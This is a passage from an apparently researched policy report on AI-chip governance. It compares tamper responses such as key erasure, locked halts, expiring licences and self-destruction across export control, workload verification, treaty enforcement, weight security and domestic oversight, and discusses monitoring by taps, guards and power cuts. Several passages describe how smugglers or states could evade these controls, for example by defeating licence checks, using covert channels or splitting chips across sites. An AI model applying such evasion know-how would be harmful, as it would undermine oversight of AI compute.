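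## Which response suits which governance goal

Under Petrie and Aarne's rule, tamper evidence is enough to verify past use, but a binding promise about future use requires that tampering permanently disable the chip.

The rule holds because a developer that presents a certificate for a training run wants others to believe it, and they will stop believing it if inspectors later find a hole in the enclosure. A developer that doesn't care what others believe can simply stop presenting certificates, so it has no reason to tamper. Verification therefore only has to deal with covert adversaries.

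A promise about the future has to hold even if the state that made it changes its mind. Suppose a state promises that its chips will not train a model above a certain size for five years. If it could cut the guarantee processor out of the circuit in the third year and keep computing, the promise would last only as long as the state wished to keep it.

### Where the rule needs qualifying

Evidence is enough only if somebody looks for it and can impose a penalty. Aarne and Petrie point out that verification cannot physically prevent a violation, or even force an owner to verify anything. It relies on threats such as ending chip sales or imposing sanctions. Evidence also comes too late if the harm happens within minutes and nobody can undo it, as when someone steals model weights.

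Permanent disablement achieves little if the owner has plenty of other chips. Aarne and Petrie accept that enforcement in selected data centers adds little to verification, because an owner willing to break the rules openly would move the work to ordinary chips. If a state had 100,000 governed chips and 400,000 ordinary ones, destroying every governed chip would remove only a fifth of its total. The supply of ordinary chips is large. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, of which the research institute Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them.

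Some promises also need to hold for only a short time. If a developer promises not to start a large training run before a summit next month, an enclosure that takes two months to defeat is good enough, and a reversible halt would be a sufficient response to tampering.

Finally, no current product meets the rule's requirement. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably break into even today's best secure enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. Self-destruction would make it more expensive for a state to break a promise, but would not prevent it from doing so.

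A designer can allow for these exceptions by asking what the attacker wants from the chip and how soon the attacker could use it. The answers differ among five common governance goals.

### Five goals and their adversaries

#### Catching diverted exports

The usual adversary is a reseller or a front company. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading supercomputers of early 2026. In November 2026, the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

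Smugglers can move chips across a border without opening the enclosures or triggering a tamper response, so location checks and inspections have to detect the move. The tamper response only helps by protecting the location check, which an owner could otherwise fake with a stolen attestation key.

If the goal is to enforce export controls, a suitable response to a break-in is to erase the attestation key, combined with a heartbeat signal that stops when the key is gone. Shipping, selling and installing the chips takes weeks, which leaves time to investigate. An expiring licence would also limit how long the buyer could use the chips. Where visits are difficult, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests video inspections with safeguards against faked footage as a cheaper but less robust follow-up.

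#### Verifying declared workloads

Here the owner is a company or state that wants its certificates accepted while it runs something else in secret. A report that arrives a few days late is still useful. The response has to stop false certificates and should preserve the evidence inspectors need. Signed logs, a permanent latch and seals largely meet these requirements. The chip should also erase its attestation key if its mesh breaks.

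Inspectors can check that the unexplained hours of computing are too few for a violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this compute accounting. At the speed assumed in the heartbeat example, a training run of 10^25 operations needs about 6.9 million chip-hours. A site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so its owner would have to account for just over 90% of them to rule out such a run, and destroying a suspect chip would not help with that.

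#### Enforcing limits on future use

The owner may start as a covert adversary and become an overt one. Defeating the first chip could take months, but the owner could then use the same method for years. The response has to deny the owner computing power, which neither reporting the tampering nor erasing an attestation key does.

That calls for the layered design described earlier, with an expiring licence, a locked halt for ambiguous events and destruction if the mesh is broken. The design is useful only if most of the owner's accelerators have it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests that the security blocks it proposes could also sign a record of the computations they have permitted, so the same hardware could support verification while the owner still cooperates.

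#### Keeping model weights secret

When the goal is to keep model weights secret, the chip's owner wants the tamper sensors to work. The adversary is a thief, a foreign intelligence service or a rogue employee, and may need to compromise only one device to get the weights. An attacker can copy them in minutes, and punishing the attacker afterwards won't make them secret again.

The device therefore has to erase its storage keys, session keys and any decrypted weights immediately, then report the event. Protecting only the component that holds the keys is not enough, because data has to be unencrypted while a chip computes with it. For this reason, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* extends tamper protection to every place where data is unencrypted, including the computing cores. Destroying the chip helps only if erasing its memory would take too long.

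#### Domestic oversight

A company that breaks national law has to hide it from its own staff as well as from the regulator, which can usually enter the building, fine the company and question witnesses. The harm again takes weeks to develop. Reports, seals and unannounced inspections therefore suit enforcement of national law, with keys erased after a clear break-in and chips halted if the company refuses an inspection.

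Domestic schemes can also start with weaker hardware. Ansari suggests adapting the performance counters already on accelerators where cloud providers cooperate, and reserving enclosed guarantee processors for cases that need more assurance. The counters would be a poor defense against a determined cheater because manufacturers designed them for debugging and firmware can access them.

| Goal | Likely adversary | How soon harm follows | What the response must deny | Best fit |
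|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catching diverted exports | Smuggler or front company | Weeks | A false location | Heartbeat, key erasure and expiring licence |
| Verifying declared workloads | Company or state that wants to be believed | Weeks | False certificates | Tamper evidence and signed logs, with key erasure after a break-in |
| Enforcing limits on future use | State that may leave a treaty | Weeks after a successful attack, then for years | Computing power | Expiring licence and locked halt, with destruction after a break-in |
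| Keeping model weights secret | Thief, spy or rogue employee | Minutes | Keys and decrypted weights | Immediate erasure, then a report |
| Domestic oversight | Company with a few insiders | Weeks | Secrecy | Reports and unannounced inspections, with a halt as backup |

### A rack cover opened at night

Suppose a hall contains 10,000 governed accelerators in racks of 72, with cameras on every aisle. At 02:10, a switch detects that somebody has opened the cover of one rack. A camera shows a person in a technician's jacket, but the schedule lists no work for that night. The mesh around every chip is intact.

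The event may well have an innocent cause. Petrie and Aarne mention that when Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, the run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, or almost nine a day. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware problems. Many such faults can be fixed without opening a rack, but a technician could easily have gone to replace a part before anyone updated the schedule.

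If the goal is to catch diverted exports, the chips should keep working so that the verifier can check whether all 72 chips still respond from the data hall at the next heartbeat signal. If someone removes a chip from its slot, it should lock until it passes a location check.

A scheme that verifies workloads also doesn't need to stop the rack. The chips record the opening and include it in their next signed message, and inspectors can examine the rack and its logs later. Halting the chips might interrupt a job that uses the whole hall, which would cost $20,000 an hour at the rent assumed earlier.

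If the goal is to limit future use, the 72 chips should lock until inspectors have examined the rack. Locking them causes little disruption, as in the cooling-failure example, unless other racks have to wait for this one. Destroying the chips would be a poor choice because the intact meshes suggest that the guarantee still holds.

If the rack is running a secret model, a much stronger response costs little. The chips can erase the storage and session keys and the decrypted weights as soon as the cover opens, while keeping their attestation keys so that they don't need re-enrolment. The owner has another copy of the model, and reloading it would take only minutes and cost about $17 in rent for the rack. If the chips waited for a guard to check the technician's badge, someone could steal the model in the meantime.

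Under domestic oversight, the company's guard checks the rack and the regulator receives the report in the morning. The regulator can ask for the work order and camera footage, then add the rack to its next unannounced inspection.

At 02:14, the mesh around one of the chips breaks. A routine repair no longer explains the event, and the attacker may be milliseconds from the keys. If the governance goal concerns exports, workloads or domestic oversight, the chip sends its prepared report and erases its attestation key, but leaves the hardware for inspectors to examine. If the chip protects weights, it erases all its secrets, and the other chips replace any session keys they shared with it. If it enforces a limit on future use, it destroys itself, and the other 71 chips stay locked.

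### A state that openly seizes its chips

Suppose instead that a state announces it is leaving an agreement, expels the inspectors and cuts the outside connections of a data center with 100,000 governed chips.

A report adds little to the announcement. The missing heartbeats confirm which chips are involved and when contact ended, which helps in planning sanctions, but there is little time to act. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 chips could perform 10^25 operations in about 2.9 days. A training run a hundred times larger would take them about 290 days, which leaves more time for diplomacy.

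Key erasure may not happen, because the state has not yet opened anything. Even if it does, chips that lose their attestation keys keep their computing power, and chips that lose their start-up keys stop working only until the state obtains decrypted firmware.

An expiring licence does work in this situation, since the state cannot renew it, but it has to be short. In Petrie's example, a licence lasts almost eight days, during which 100,000 chips could perform about 2.7 × 10^25 operations. To keep the total below 10^25, licences for such a site would have to last less than three days, and the state must not have stockpiled any.

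Once the chips halt, the state can try to defeat the licence check, losing some of them as it learns how. Suppose it finds a method that works and can alter 100 chips a day. If it put each chip to work immediately, it would reach 10^25 operations after about 76 days. Permanent disablement would then have given the other states the time it took to find the method, plus those 76 days.

A destructive response does not delay a state that finds a flaw it can exploit through a cable. The response starts when a sensor detects a break-in, and a software attack need not trigger any sensor.

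A designer could make chips destroy themselves after a long period without contact, whether or not anyone had opened them. That would defeat some of these attacks, but a war or the collapse of the licence issuer could then destroy every lawful owner's chips too. A long lock followed by inspection is better unless the parties consider a fleet of chips outside their control more dangerous than that loss.

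### Guards, cameras and a power switch

Some researchers would avoid most of these problems by protecting the building instead of the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. If inspectors can examine the hardware in person, there is less need for chips that can diagnose an attack by themselves.

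#### Monitoring the cables

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a design that needs no chip trusted by both sides. It extends the network taps described earlier:

1. Taps on the cables compute hashes of all traffic between the AI servers and the outside world.
2. The verifier receives the hashes, while the owner keeps the original data.
3. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the owner loads the matching data into an isolated system inside the facility.
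4. Two sets of computers, one trusted by each side, repeat the computation and check whether it followed the rules.
5. If the two sets agree, only their verdict leaves the building.

An altered accelerator could still compute, but its owner would have to get instructions in and results out without the taps recording them. If the owner switched off the taps, the verifier would notice the missing hashes. A hidden channel might exist, such as a signal in a power cable, but a slow one is of little use. MIRI calculates that sending out a model with 70 billion parameters at 5 kilobits per second would take more than three years.

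Cankaya assumes a covert adversary and a verifier with extensive access. The verifier continuously monitors who enters the data center, which devices they touch, the cabling of the taps and the outer perimeter. Inspectors also check random samples of the equipment, but they don't have to examine the inside of the AI chips.

This arrangement makes an ambiguous alarm easier to resolve. A failed hash check could come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations to determine whether the cause was a fault or malice.

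Physical access can also help enforce limits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes groups of chips (128, for example) with fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. Such a group could answer text queries but not contribute efficiently to a large training run spread across many groups. Inspectors would have to make sure nobody added a faster cable.

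#### Cutting the power

Koopmanschap and Barten sort enforcement measures by purpose: stopping misuse of monitored chips, keeping new chips inside the monitored system, and finding hidden chips. For the first purpose, they assume that every relevant accelerator is in a monitored facility and that inspectors initially have ongoing physical access. If monitoring cannot settle a doubt, the operator switches off the hardware and inspectors verify that it stays off. As a last resort, the operator cuts power to the whole facility from a single point.

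Koopmanschap and Barten consider complete shutdown reliable in the worst case, but a power cut is reversible, so it works only while someone willing to enforce it controls the switch. If a company defies its government, police can take over the building and keep the power off. If the government itself is the violator, its soldiers can remove the inspectors and turn the power back on. That second case depends on sovereignty, which Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately leave out because they assess only technical feasibility.

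#### Can this replace destructive responses?

Reporting is probably enough for verifying workloads and for domestic oversight, because adversaries in both cases need to stay hidden and a guard can investigate an opened rack without destroying anything. Cankaya wants a system that operators can install within weeks or months, at less than 10% and ideally less than 1% of the cost of the monitored hardware. Guarantees built into the accelerator would take years longer. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration tap to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. The full design is still a working draft, and its security depends on tests that nobody has done yet.

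Model weights need both physical security and fast erasure. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities with restricted physical access and one-way data links. RAND says organizations can build them now with proven technology, though limited connectivity and fixed software make them unsuitable for many uses. Guards reduce the chance that a thief reaches a chip, but a rogue employee may already be inside, so fast erasure remains useful.

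Building security helps less with diverted exports, because exporters sell to many customers and cannot put trusted guards in every data hall. It also cannot constrain a state that is willing to expel the guards. If the chips needed frequent licence renewals that inspectors had to approve from inside the facility, a state that expelled the inspectors would also lose the use of the chips, unless it could defeat the hardware.

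### How many chips does a violation need?

Losing track of one accelerator can be harmless or disastrous, depending on the governance goal. One compromised chip may be enough to steal a model. Aarne and Petrie add that a few chips may be enough to run or fine-tune a model against the rules, while developing a powerful new model in secret would take many.

The table shows the difference for training, assuming that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, as in the earlier examples, and that larger groups of chips lose no efficiency.

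| Chips out of sight | Time to perform 10^25 operations | A reasonable reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 790 years | Ask the owner and check at the next visit |
| 1,000 | About 290 days | Inspect within weeks |
| 10,000 | About 29 days | Inspect within days |
| 100,000 | About 2.9 days | Rely on limits already built into the chips |

One missing chip therefore doesn't justify a destructive response if the only concern is a large training run. But if that chip holds the weights of a secret model, the first row of the table doesn't apply, and the keys need to have been erased already.

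Small losses can also add up. If a country had a million governed chips and reported 1% of them lost each year, it could hide 10,000 in one year. Aarne and Petrie observe that the excuse that chips were lost works only if chips actually go missing at a noticeable rate, so better record-keeping makes it less believable. The registry should add up losses across all of a country's sites, because each site's losses might look ordinary on their own.

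Other states also can't count on finding the missing chips later. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 megawatts, equivalent to about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. An owner could split 10,000 chips between two sites of 5,000, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that sites of about that size might do a large training run together.

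The number of chips needed for a dangerous training run may also fall as training methods improve. If a run needed only a tenth as many operations, 1,000 missing chips could complete it in 29 days. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore ask at what level of computing power each policy stops working, and they expect the search for hidden facilities to fail first.

This changes the value of a destructive response. In the earlier fleet example, when a $1 billion harm requires 10,000 chips, each chip's share of the harm is $100,000, which barely justifies destroying the chip even after a broken mesh. At 1,000 chips, the share is $1 million, and destruction after a broken mesh is clearly worthwhile. At 100 chips, the share is $10 million, and destruction would be justified after an average alarm, even though heat and power faults cause many of the alarms. A scheme that starts with reports and reversible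 halts may therefore need stricter responses later. Manufacturers have to build some of these, such as antifuses, into the chip years before anyone knows whether they will be needed.
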